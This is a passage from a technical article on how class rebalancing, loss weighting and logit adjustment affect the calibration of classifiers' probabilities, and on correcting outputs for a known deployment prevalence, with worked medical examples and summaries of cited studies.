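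| TabPFN | Undersampled | 0.78 | 0.193 | −1.31 | 0.91 |
| TabPFN | SMOTE | 0.77 | 0.158 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The log-odds of the original priors are −1.82 for diabetes and −1.29 for ketones. Undersampling gave intercepts of −1.83 and −1.31, almost exactly as the formula predicts, so the closed-form correction should work well for both networks. After SMOTE, the slopes were 0.62 and 0.48, so adding a constant to the log-odds is not enough.

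Oversampling shifted the feedforward network's probabilities nearly as far as undersampling did, but it left TabPFN's probabilities too low on average, the opposite of the expected error. The prior correction would lower them further. The ketone data set is small, so a single row supports only limited conclusions, but it does show that the class counts in a training set can be a poor guide to how far a model's probabilities have shifted.

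Tree ensembles depart from the theory more clearly. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, trained random forests and gradient-boosted trees on five public data sets with 1.9 to 70 negatives per positive. The average ECE, here computed from the positive-class probability, was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling.

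Liu recommends class weights when calibration matters, inferring that the harm comes from changing the data rather than from rebalancing the loss. This advice probably doesn't carry over to networks, since Caplin and colleagues found that weights shifted their networks' outputs by the full predicted amount. The trees in Liu's forests had no depth limit. A tree that keeps splitting until each leaf holds a single class outputs 0 or 1 whatever the weights are, so the weights can only affect where it splits.

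Undersampling worsened calibration most on the most imbalanced data set, where 34 of 2,417 cases were positive and ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the tiny training set, because a forest trained on a balanced random sample of the same size, about 50 cases, had nearly the same ECE. But that sample was balanced too, so the comparison can't separate the loss of data from the change in prior. The change in prior alone could produce an error this large, since a model that learned nothing from balanced data would predict 0.5 for every case and have an ECE of 0.486.

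Liu also tried the analytic prior correction on boosted trees trained with SMOTE. Average ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096, and ECE on a census data set rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression, which uses held-out labels to fit an increasing function from scores to probabilities, reduced the average to 0.026.

Liu hypothesises that SMOTE's change to p(x|y) explains the result. SMOTE had raised the boosted trees' ECE only from 0.082 to 0.089, so a full prior correction had little to undo, which suggests a more specific explanation. Many columns in the census data can only be 0 or 1, and interpolation produces fractions that no real person has. The trees may have learned to recognise synthetic people and kept roughly the original probabilities for real ones. Liu did not test the correction on undersampled models, where it should work in theory.

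One network study seems to give the opposite result. Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Too Sure to Be Safe*, trained networks to detect anomalies in computer logs, where anomalies are rare. Class weights reduced the average confidence of wrong predictions from 0.996 to 0.718 and lowered the calibration error on anomalous logs.

However, a measure computed only on true anomalies improves whenever the predicted probability of an anomaly rises, whether or not the new probabilities match the frequencies. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues criticise an earlier study for using Brier scores in this way. It is more puzzling that over- and undersampling made little difference to these detectors. A confidence of 0.996 on errors suggests that the networks' outputs were far from any posterior even before resampling.

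### Moving the threshold instead

People rebalance classes so that models find more of the rare class. With 1% positives and the usual threshold of 0.5, the logistic regressions of van den Goorbergh and colleagues had a median sensitivity of zero, so at least half of them found no positive cases. Either rebalancing or lowering the threshold fixed this.

In the ideal case, as in the hospital example, acting on predicted probabilities above 0.5 after training on balanced data selects the same cases as acting on those above the prior after training on the original data.

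Van den Goorbergh and colleagues compared logistic regression with and without rebalancing on data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. Without rebalancing, standard logistic regression had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96% at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training set, gave about the same results as rebalancing, with sensitivities of 69% to 75% and specificities of 74% to 78%. But if a clinic wanted to refer women with a risk of 30% or more, the rebalanced models would refer so many women with benign tumours that referring nobody would be better, given the trade-off between missed malignant tumours and unnecessary referrals implied by that threshold.

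Intharah and colleagues also found an advantage for threshold tuning in random forests and gradient boosting. On data from 34 sources, a tuned threshold scored higher than SMOTE by a median of about 0.04 on the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which rewards balance between the two. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) treats the benefit of threshold tuning as already well established, and cites a comparison in which it was more consistently effective than SMOTE or class weights.

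Rebalancing sometimes improves a model's ranking of cases, which changing the threshold cannot do. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark by Kovács on 104 data sets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of all four types of model, including a simple neural network. For support vector machines, the average rose from 0.857 to 0.900. However, the benchmark did not include strong tree ensembles, and later work found that balancing helps weak models but not strong ones.

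Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi suggest that undersampling might improve ranking because it widens the differences between small probabilities. With β = 0.05, probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 become 0.17 and 0.29, which are easier to tell apart if the estimation error hasn't grown as much as the gap. In one of their simulations with 5% positives, this condition held for 89% of test points, and for those points the rank correlation with the true posterior rose from 0.30 to 0.75.

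The argument assumes that errors are equally large at every probability. Logistic regression and neural networks estimate log-odds, and undersampling adds the same constant to the log-odds of both cases, so the gap between them stays at 0.70. Undersampling is therefore less likely to help these models, and it still discards training data.

Rebalancing can also make a network easier to train. Caplin and colleagues used batches of 16 images, and with 2% positives, 72% of such batches would contain no pneumonia cases. Their unweighted networks were still calibrated, so this need not be a serious problem. Intharah and colleagues report that, for image networks with many rare classes, rebalancing late in training or only for the final classifier worked better than rebalancing from the start. Both methods still change the class prior built into the final probabilities.

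Some tests give every class equal weight. Balanced accuracy, for example, is the average of the accuracies within each class, which equals the accuracy in a population where all classes are equally common. A network trained with rebalanced classes has the right prior for that population, although correcting an ordinary network's outputs for equal class frequencies would estimate the same posterior.

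Good results on a balanced test set can mislead people about how accurate the probabilities will be in the real population. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications of SMOTE resample the whole data set before splitting off the test cases. The test set then has the same artificial class frequencies as the training set, so a calibration check on it cannot reveal the error that resampling introduced.

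## Why networks trained on few minority examples miss even the training posterior

The prior correction turns the source posterior into the target posterior, so it requires a network that has learned the source posterior. Networks often fail to learn it when some classes are rare. Adjusting the outputs after training can correct a constant error in each class's logit or a wrong scale shared by all the logits, but it can't fully repair a wrong ranking of the inputs.

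### Constant, scale and ranking errors

Suppose the source population contains three equally common groups of images, A, B and C, with true probabilities of disease of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50. Three networks get these wrong in different ways:

| Error | Output for A | Output for B | Output for C | Posterior error (nats) | After the best correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.27 | 0.054 | 0 |
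| Scale | 0.0004 | 0.012 | 0.50 | 0.062 | 0 |
| Ranking | 0.02 or 0.10 | 0.02 or 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.023 | 0.010 |

In the network with the constant error, the log-odds are 1 too low for every image, so adding 1 corrects them exactly. In the network with the scale error, the log-odds are twice what they should be, so temperature scaling with T = 2, which divides them by 2, corrects them exactly. Bias-corrected temperature scaling can correct both kinds of error at once.

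The network with the ranking error cannot distinguish A from B. It gives each of these images 0.02 or 0.10 at random, so it ranks some images from A above some from B. The actual frequency of disease is 0.06 for both outputs, so the best correction is to replace both with 0.06. This leaves 0.010 nats of grouping loss, which recalibration can't remove. Reducing it requires a network that can distinguish the two groups, which usually means more examples of the rare class or a better model.

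### Few examples in many dimensions

A class with few examples gives a poor estimate of p(x|y). In the previous section's training set of 600 patients, six were sick, and the measurement's true mean among the sick was 1. The average of six such measurements has a standard error of 0.41. Suppose a model is given everything else about the two classes and estimates only this mean. For a patient with x = 3, the true probability of disease is 0.80. The model gives 0.89 if its estimate of the mean is one standard error too high and 0.62 if it is one standard error too low. With 600 sick patients, the range would narrow to between 0.79 and 0.82.

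The problem grows with the number of measurements. With 100 independent measurements per patient, the average of the six sick patients is about √(100/6), or 4.1, from the true average, compared with 0.41 for the 594 healthy patients. If the true averages of the two classes are 2 apart, the estimated difference between them is mostly due to chance. A model that relies on chance differences between the classes will rank new patients in the wrong order.

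Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, worked out the consequences for linear classifiers, including the last layer of a network. One of their simulations had 10,000 cases with 4,000 measurements each, and 15% of the cases were in the rare class. With so many measurements, a linear classifier can separate the training cases perfectly even though the classes overlap. On new cases, the logits of each class followed a normal curve, and the two curves overlapped. On training cases, the curves were the same except that the classifier had moved every case near the boundary or on the wrong side of it to a fixed distance on the correct side, including more than half of the rare class. The same pattern appeared in last layers fitted to real images and film reviews.

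A network's outputs on its own training data can hide the overlap between classes, so recalibration needs held-out examples. Lyu and colleagues prove that giving the rare class a larger margin changes only the classifier's constant term. This can even out the two classes' error rates, but it doesn't change how the classifier ranks examples.

In their simulations, calibration error grew as the rare class became rarer, even after the best such rebalancing. Part of this is probably a constant error, because the rebalancing aimed at equal error rates in the two classes, while the test cases apparently kept the original class frequencies.

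Wrong labels also do more damage when a class is rare. A network trained on them is fitted to the posterior of the recorded labels, as Akhtar, J. and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels*. If 1% of patients are sick and 1% of the healthy ones are mislabeled "sick", about half of the patients labeled "sick" are healthy, and more data with the same error rate would not change that.

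### Features that fail on new images

Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, trained networks on photographs of 365 kinds of place, with between 5 and 4,980 training images per class. They measured recall, the share of a class's images that the network classifies correctly. One network, trained with an adjustment for class frequency, had a recall of 84% on training images from common classes and 83% on those from rare classes. On test images, its recall was 35% for common classes and 20% for rare ones.

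Other researchers have looked for the cause in the features the network computes before its last layer. *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2022) compared these features between training and test images and found a particularly large gap for rare classes. *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data* (2022) suggests a reason. In its image networks, a few features with very high values produced most of the logit for a rare class, while the logit for the largest class came from many features. If a new image lacks one of those few features, the network loses much of its evidence for the rare class.

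The extreme case is minority collapse, which *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) derives from a simplified model of a network. Beyond a certain degree of imbalance, the network gives all the rare classes equal probabilities, whatever the input. No correction can then recover which of the rare classes an input belongs to.

Networks can also fail to learn rare classes. On ImageNet-LT, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes with 5 to 1,280 training images each, Zhu and colleagues found that standard training gave a test recall of 66% for common classes and 9% for rare ones. Recall on the rare classes' training images was only about twice their test recall.

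### Logits that keep growing

Scale errors often come from overconfidence in networks that have fitted their training data. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that, at perfect training accuracy, multiplying all the logits by any number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41 nats. Doubling the logits reduces it to 0.14, although the network has learned nothing new about the image. In the networks that *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) examined, training beyond perfect training accuracy mainly scaled up the logits and didn't move the decision boundary.

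*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) found that two training settings eventually stop the logits from growing. One is weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights a little at each step, and the other is a small constant in Adam, a common training algorithm. The logits' final size therefore depends on these settings as well as on the strength of the evidence in the images.

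Inflated logits also make the prior correction inaccurate. Suppose the true log-odds of disease are 2 in a balanced source population, but the network outputs 6, three times the true value. Correcting for a prevalence of 1% subtracts 4.60, which leaves log-odds of 1.40, a probability of 0.80. The corrected log-odds should be −2.60, a probability of 0.07. Dividing the network's log-odds by 3 before subtracting gives the correct result.

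A single temperature may not be enough if the logits are more inflated for some classes than for others. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports large calibration errors after ordinary temperature scaling on imbalanced versions of the 100-class photograph dataset. However, researchers usually test such networks on data where all classes are equally common, so part of the remaining error may come from the change in prior, which no temperature can remove.

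### Why class weights fade

The previous section showed that weighting a class in the loss should have the same effect on the outputs as multiplying its number of examples. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that the effect of weighting can disappear. They trained networks to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with weights from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, most of the weights made no visible difference.

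Weighting the loss has less effect as the network's logits grow. Let m be the log-odds that the network gives to the correct class of a training example. When m is large, the loss is close to e⁻ᵐ, and multiplying it by a weight v gives e^(−(m − log v)). A weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering m by log 256, or about 5.5. That matters when m is about 5, but much less when m has grown to 50. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyse this process formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

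Earlier theory shows that when a linear network separates its training data, the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Its position then depends only on where the examples lie, so neither duplicating nor weighting them has a lasting effect. Undersampling can still move the boundary because it removes examples.

Loss weights change the order in which a network learns classes. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits from four classes, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the common classes apart by step 40 but could not tell the rare ones apart until step 183. With weights, it had made similar progress on all four classes by step 70. In the simplified model they used to explain this, training ends at the same logits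 with or without weights.

Byrd and Lipton partly restored the effect of the class weights with an L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, but not with dropout, which switches off random units during training. With the penalty, the size of the effect depends on the penalty's strength as well as on the class weights. However, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and found that the penalty helped when the training images were balanced across classes but not when they were imbalanced.

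This makes it risky to undo class weights by formula. Suppose a network trained with weights of 99 to 1 gives an image a 0.02 probability of pneumonia, and the weights have had no lasting effect. Dividing out the weights would reduce a correct 0.02 to 0.0002. Caplin and colleagues' X-ray networks showed the full predicted shift, probably because those networks hadn't separated their training data. Byrd and Lipton mostly measured predicted classes, so their results don't show how much of the shift in probabilities survives.

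### The effective prior

Since neither the class counts nor the weights reliably show which prior a network's outputs contain, one can try to measure it. The effective prior of a class is the average probability that the network gives it over n inputs from the source population:

effective prior of class k = (1/n) Σᵢ pₖ(xᵢ)

If a network's outputs are calibrated for each class in the source population, the effective prior for a class equals that class's share of the population. *Prior2Posterior* (Bhat, More and colleagues, 2024) measured the effective prior on the 100-class photographs, after removing images so that the largest class had 200 times as many training images as the smallest. The effective prior was higher than the class share for common classes and lower for the others.

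Zhu and colleagues measured the same average on several data sets. The table shows how far it lay above or below the class share in networks with standard training:

| Training images | Largest class over smallest | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | 10 | +1% | −0.3% | −5% |
| 10 classes | 100 | +1% | −3% | −20% |
| 100 classes | 10 | +6% | −5% | −29% |
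| 100 classes | 100 | +4% | −18% | −72% |
| ImageNet-LT | 256 | +0.5% | −2% | −13% |

If the whole error is a constant, a 72% shortfall for a rare class means its log-odds are too low by about 1.3. The error can also go in the other direction, as it did when Bhat and colleagues retrained networks with a loss that adjusts for class frequency and the effective prior of rare classes was above their share.

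Both groups used training images, which limits what can be concluded from their figures. The last layer of a network normally has an adjustable constant for each class, called the bias. *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications* (2026) proves that the gradient for the bias is the sum, over training examples, of the predicted probability minus the label (1 for examples of the class and 0 for the rest). At a minimum of the loss this sum is zero, so the effective prior on the training data exactly equals the class share, however wrong the network is on new images. The two can differ if weight decay or early stopping keeps the network away from that minimum. Held-out source images would be more informative, but Bhat and colleagues point out that held-out sets are often too small for accurate estimates.

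The effective prior also does not separate constant errors from scale errors. In the three-group example, the true share of disease is 0.207. The network with the scale error has an effective prior of 0.171, although its constant is right. Correcting this difference as if it were a constant error would reduce the posterior error only from 0.062 to 0.056 nats, and it would raise the one correct output from 0.50 to 0.56. The network with the ranking error has an effective prior equal to the true share, so this measurement does not reveal its error.

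Bhat and colleagues tested whether the effective prior works better than class counts in a prior correction. Their test images were equally common in all 100 classes:

| Largest training class over smallest | Accuracy without correction | With class counts | With the effective prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 43.4% | 48.7% | 49.6% |
| 100 | 47.6% | 52.9% | 53.4% |
| 10 | 64.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% |

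Most of the gain came from correcting for the class counts, and the effective prior added at most one percentage point. The effective prior was more useful for networks whose training had already adjusted for class frequency. Correcting these networks again with the counts lowered accuracy on ImageNet-LT, while correcting with the effective prior raised the best network's accuracy from 53.8% to 54.7%.

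Bhat and colleagues did not report calibration, so these results provide little evidence about it. They also multiplied the log of the effective prior by a number tuned on held-out data, which can improve decisions without improving probabilities. In the example with tripled logits, subtracting 3 × 4.60 from the log-odds gives −7.8. The network now correctly predicts "healthy", but the probability it gives for disease is 0.0004 when it should be 0.07.

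Yavari and Moallem (2026), in *Neural Prior Estimation*, tried to learn the prior during training instead. They added a small layer that takes the network's features and produces one number per class. Each training example pushes up only the number for its own class, so common classes get more pushes. In a simplified model with N examples of a class and a penalty of strength λ on large values, the number η settles where

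η(1 + e^η) = N/λ

For large N, η is approximately log(N/λ) − log log(N/λ). A prior correction requires the first term, and the second is an error that also depends on N. With λ = 1, η is 4.67 for a class with 500 examples and 1.18 for a class with 5. The difference of 3.49 implies that the first class is 33 times as common as the second, but it is 100 times as common.

In a trained network, the learned numbers followed the general order of the class counts. They were too high for classes whose features were widely spread and too low for classes with compact features, so they reflect more than class frequency. With one added layer, accuracy was within one percentage point of that of a count-based correction in all 12 comparisons, and higher in four. Yavari and Moallem did not report calibration either. Current evidence therefore doesn't show that either way of measuring the prior gives better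 probabilities than the class counts.

### Adjusting by more than the class counts

Zhu and colleagues used the measured averages to argue for a stronger adjustment than the class counts imply. During training, their method adds β log N to the logit of each class, where N is the number of training examples in that class. The term is left out after training. With β = 1 and unlimited data, the remaining logits give the posterior for equally common classes. They argue that another value of β may work better with limited data.

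They trained one network on balanced data and another on imbalanced data, then averaged each network's outputs over the same imbalanced training images. On the 100-class photographs with an imbalance ratio of 100, the balanced network's average output for rare classes was four times their share of the images, while the imbalanced network's was 72% below that share. They used the ratio of the two averages to measure how much the imbalanced network favours each class. They assumed that this ratio is a power of N, with β as the exponent.

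Zhu and colleagues describe this as a heuristic, and it fails in a simple case where the answer is known. For the first section's X-ray finding at 1% prevalence, the network trained on balanced data gives an average disease probability of 32%, while a perfect network trained at that prevalence gives 1%. The ratio of these averages implies β = 0.84, but the correct value is 1.

In practice, they chose β by trying values from 1 upwards. For the photographs of places, they chose 1.3, which gave the highest average test recall. Compared with β = 1, this raised recall on rare classes from 18.5% to 24.2% and lowered it on common classes from 36.7% to 34.2%. The average over all classes rose only from 29.4% to 30.1%. Because they chose β for recall, and the theoretical guarantee doesn't generally hold for values other than 1, the probabilities would still need recalibration.

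Better features helped much more. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to images of the same class. With β = 1, it raised average recall from 29.4% to 34.5%, and tuning β added another 0.6 points.

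## Correcting the probabilities when the deployment frequencies are known

A hospital can often find out how common a disease is among its patients before it starts using a classifier. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, suggest medical records and epidemiological research as sources. With that figure, the hospital can correct the network's probabilities without labelling any images of its own. The full procedure has five steps:

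1. Fit a calibrator on held-out source data, for example BCTS, which has one temperature and a constant for each class.
2. Average the calibrated probabilities over the same held-out data. The average for each class is the source prior.
3. Multiply each calibrated probability by the target prior over the source prior.
4. Divide the results by their sum.
5. Choose the action with the lowest expected cost.

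The first four steps follow Alexandari and colleagues, whose procedure also estimates the target prior.

Suppose a network trained on three equally common classes gives an input calibrated probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the classes make up 10%, 20% and 70% of cases in deployment. The source prior is 1/3 for every class, so the ratios in step 3 are 0.3, 0.6 and 2.1. Multiplying the probabilities by these ratios gives 0.18, 0.18 and 0.21, which sum to 0.57. Dividing by this sum gives corrected probabilities of about 0.316, 0.316 and 0.368, so the predicted class changes from the first to the third.

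The third class is the best choice if all errors have the same loss. Suppose instead that missing a case of the first class has a loss of 2 and any other error has a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 2 × 0.316 + 0.316 = 0.95 for choosing the third class, 1.00 for the second and 0.68 for the first, so the first is the best choice although it is not the most likely.

A decision rule tuned on source data has no such guarantee. On 24 two-class medical tasks, Godau and colleagues found that thresholds tuned on development data did not carry over to other prevalences. Choosing the more likely class after recalibrating for the target prevalence gave the best accuracy at every prevalence they tried, with an error rate 25% lower on average than without recalibration. (It was not the best rule for some other measures, such as the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.)

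### Which source prior to divide by

Step 2 is useful even though the class counts are usually known, because the held-out data may have different class frequencies from the training data. With BCTS, the average calibrated probability of each class equals that class's share of the held-out data, for the same reason that the last layer's bias has this effect on training data. If the held-out data are balanced, for example, the fitted constants turn the outputs into probabilities for a balanced population, and dividing by the training counts would then correct for the imbalance twice.

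Sipka and colleagues compared the two choices on photographs, using known target frequencies. They averaged the outputs over training images. The table gives accuracy after a change from imbalanced training data to balanced test data, or the reverse:

| Data | No correction | Class counts | Class counts after BCTS | Average output | Average output after BCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes, to balanced | 31.7% | 34.0% | 30.4% | 34.1% | 34.5% |
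| 100 classes, to imbalanced | 63.8% | 69.1% | 70.6% | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| Places, to balanced | 25.1% | 28.0% | 27.4% | 33.0% | 33.5% |
| ImageNet-LT, to balanced | 34.3% | 37.4% | 36.1% | 37.3% | 37.5% |

Calibrating first and dividing by the average output gave the highest accuracy in every row. Sipka and colleagues warn that BCTS is unreliable for networks trained on imbalanced data, because its constants may fit errors in the held-out set. In these results, however, BCTS lowered accuracy only when combined with class counts. Dividing by the average output probably avoids this loss because a constant that is too high for a class also raises that class's average output, so the division removes part of the error.

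They also retrained each network with examples drawn at the target frequencies. On all four tasks, this was less accurate than correcting with the average output, and on the three with imbalanced training data it was worse than making no correction. They retrained only once per task, but the differences were large. On the 100-class photographs with a balanced test set, retraining gave an accuracy of 22.4%.

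### Why calibration comes first

Suppose a network trained on balanced classes produces log-odds twice as large as they should be, and it gives a patient a 0.99 probability of disease, or log-odds of 4.60. Correcting directly for a deployment prevalence of 1% subtracts 4.60 and gives a probability of 0.50. Calibrating first halves the log-odds to 2.30, a probability of 0.91. Subtracting 4.60 then gives log-odds of −2.30, a probability of 0.091.

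Applying the same temperature after the correction does not help, because it would halve the correction as well as the network's log-odds, and this patient's probability would stay at 0.50.

Godau and colleagues combine calibration and correction in a single fit. They fit a temperature and a constant for each class on held-out data, weighting the loss on each example by its class's frequency in deployment divided by that class's frequency in the held-out data. As with class weights in training, the fitted probabilities then estimate the posterior under the deployment frequencies.

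They tested this on 30 medical image tasks, with the largest class in deployment up to 10 times as common as the smallest. They compared it with no recalibration, with temperature scaling, and with fits that left out the weights or the constants. Only the fit with both constants and weights kept the class-by-class calibration error close to zero throughout. Only one of 53 papers that had used the same data sets mentioned recalibration.

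The weighted fit can be better if no single temperature suits every input, because it gives most weight to the kinds of cases that are common in deployment. But it can also depend on very few examples. If 10 of 1,000 held-out patients are sick and half the patients in deployment will be, those 10 carry half the total weight in estimating the temperature. Fitting on unweighted source data weights all 1,000 patients equally, and lets the hospital update the correction for a new prevalence without refitting.

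### Putting the correction into the training loss

One can also make the adjustment during training. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) proposed the loss that Zhu and colleagues later tuned. It adds τ log π to each class's logit during training only, where π is the class's share of the training data and τ is the strength (β in the previous section). In *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) derived the same loss with τ = 1 and called it balanced softmax.

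The raw outputs of such a network no longer carry the training prior. At the minimum of the loss, the softmax of the adjusted logits equals the source posterior, which is proportional to p(x|y)π. Removing the added term leaves

exp(zₖ) ∝ p(x|k) · πₖ^(1−τ)

The raw outputs are therefore the posterior class probabilities for a population whose class prior is proportional to π^(1−τ). When τ = 1, all classes are equally common in that population.

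The next table applies the formula to a training set in which 1% of patients are sick. The last column is the raw output for a patient with the X-ray finding from the first section, which appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy:

| Strength τ | Prevalence carried by the raw outputs | Output for a patient with the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 |
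| 1.3 | 80% | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 91% | 0.98 |

When the strength τ is not 1, the source prior in step 3 should be π^(1−τ), rescaled to sum to one. A user who instead assumes that the raw outputs are for equally common classes will get the wrong probabilities. With τ = 1.3, the value that Zhu and colleagues chose for their photographs of places, correcting from 50% to 1% would give a patient with the finding a 0.14 probability of disease instead of 0.039. Fitting BCTS on held-out data avoids this problem, because the calibrated outputs have the same prior as the held-out data, whatever τ was.

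A trained network's prior may also differ from the one the formula predicts. Bhat and colleagues prove that the right divisor for a logit-adjusted network is its average raw output over inputs with the target class frequencies. They applied this kind of correction to published methods for imbalanced data, and accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points in all 12 combinations of method and data set. The remaining errors in the prior therefore seem to have had little effect on decisions, although they could have affected the probabilities more.

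Correcting twice is a more serious mistake. Menon and colleagues warn against correcting for the training frequencies after training with their loss. In the example, a network trained with τ = 1 already gives the finding its balanced probability of 0.80, and dividing by the training prior again would raise this to 0.997. Ren and colleagues found a similar problem when they combined balanced softmax with batches containing equal numbers from each class. The batches already remove the imbalance, so adding log π in the loss favours the rare classes. If the network reached the minimum of this loss, its raw outputs would correspond to a prevalence of 99% for a disease with a prevalence of 1% in the original data.

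For classification alone, making the correction during training works slightly better than making it afterwards. Menon and colleagues measured the average error per class on four imbalanced image data sets. Correcting an ordinary network's outputs with τ = 1 lowered this error by 3.4 to 4.7 percentage points, and training with the adjusted loss instead lowered it by a further 0.3 to 2.1 points. Someone who already has a trained network therefore loses little by correcting its outputs instead of retraining it. The two methods would give the same solution if the loss were convex, but network training can end at different minima.

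Some newer losses preserve the best decision but not the probabilities. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) extends logit adjustment to generalised cross-entropy, which has a parameter q between 0 and 1 and reduces to ordinary cross-entropy at q = 0. It adds (log π)/(1 − q) to each logit. At the minimum, the raw outputs are the balanced posterior raised to the power 1/(1 − q) and renormalised. With q = 0.5, the finding's probability is 0.94 instead of 0.80. The network still ranks the classes correctly, but its logits must be divided by 2 before any prior correction.

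### Tuning the strength after training

Before calibration with class constants became a standard first step, some researchers dealt with imperfect networks by tuning the correction itself. Tian, Glaser and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Re-calibration for Imbalanced Datasets*, proposed a compromise between the original and the corrected probabilities, which they called the rebalanced posterior when fully corrected:

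p(y|x) ∝ pₛ(y|x) · [pₜ(y) / pₛ(y)]^λ

Setting λ = 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and λ = 1 applies the full prior correction. Tian and colleagues chose the λ that performed best on labelled validation data. They argued that the full correction can be too strong or too weak when a network has not learned the source posterior exactly. One of their reasons was that dividing by the training frequencies leads to many false detections of small classes when networks label the pixels of an image. Some of these false detections would probably occur even with exact posteriors, because the division assumes that all classes are equally common, while small classes remain rare in most test images.

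Menon and colleagues tuned the correction of ordinary networks in the same way and explained more clearly why tuning helps. Subtracting τ log π from the logits ranks the classes exactly as dividing the logits by τ and then subtracting log π would, so tuning τ affects the ranking as tuning a temperature would. In their experiments, the best τ lowered the average error per class from 22.6% to 19.1% on photographs in 10 classes, but by at most 0.3 percentage points on the other three data sets.

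The ranking is the same, but the probabilities differ, as the previous section showed with tripled logits. If the network was already calibrated, a correction strength λ below 1 leaves part of the source prior in place. For example, with λ = 0.5 and a deployment prevalence of 1%, a network trained on balanced classes would give probabilities suited to a prevalence of 9.1%.

The value of a single number tuned for accuracy can therefore reflect both a scale error and a change in prior. BCTS followed by the full ratio corrects them separately, so anyone who needs probabilities now has little reason to use posterior rebalancing.

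### Moving the threshold as the prior changes

With two classes, one can keep the network's outputs fixed and change only the threshold for acting on them. Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, does this by converting each output into a likelihood ratio, p(x|positive)/p(x|negative). The conversion multiplies the output's odds by the number of negatives per positive in the training data. The method predicts "positive" when the ratio exceeds

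(cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed case) × (share of negatives / share of positives)

This gives the same decisions as applying the prior correction and then Elkan's cost-based threshold. The method also updates the class shares as unlabelled cases arrive.

"Bregman-calibrated" means the training loss is lowest when the outputs equal the posterior. The method uses squared error, but ordinary cross-entropy has the same property. On mammography data, ECE was 0.007 with squared error, 0.023 with cross-entropy alone and 0.010 with cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling.

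Alsulaimawi considers an ECE below 0.05 good enough for the prior correction, but this threshold seems too lenient. An error of 0.05 increases the odds by 22% if it raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.55, and by 59% if it raises one from 0.10 to 0.15. The correction multiplies all odds by the same number, so the corrected odds are off by the same percentages.

Much of the reported advantage over logit adjustment also comes from averaging several networks. When the ratio of negatives to positives in a biological data set fell to a quarter of its training value, the method had an F1 score of 0.63 with five networks and 0.57 with one, compared with 0.55 for logit adjustment.

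### When the assumed frequencies are wrong

*Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), a survey, notes that the class frequencies in deployment are usually unavailable. A rough estimate of them can still remove most of the error. An error in the assumed prevalence multiplies every patient's corrected odds by the same factor, which is the odds of disease at the assumed prevalence divided by the odds at the true prevalence.

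The table shows the effect for a network trained on balanced classes and used where 1% of patients are sick. The hospital considers a missed case 9 times as bad as a false alarm, so it wants to act when the risk is above 10%. The last column is the posterior error of the X-ray network from the first section:

| Assumed prevalence | An output of 0.80 becomes | An output of 0.99 becomes | True risk above which the hospital acts | Posterior error (nats) |
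|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.020 | 0.33 | 18% | 0.002 |
| 1% (correct) | 0.039 | 0.50 | 10% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.075 | 0.67 | 5.2% | 0.003 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.84 | 2.1% | 0.023 |
| 50% (no correction) | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.11% | 0.453 |

Correcting with an assumed prevalence of 5%, five times the true value, still removes 95% of the posterior error. The probabilities for individual patients can still be far off, especially when the evidence for disease is strong.

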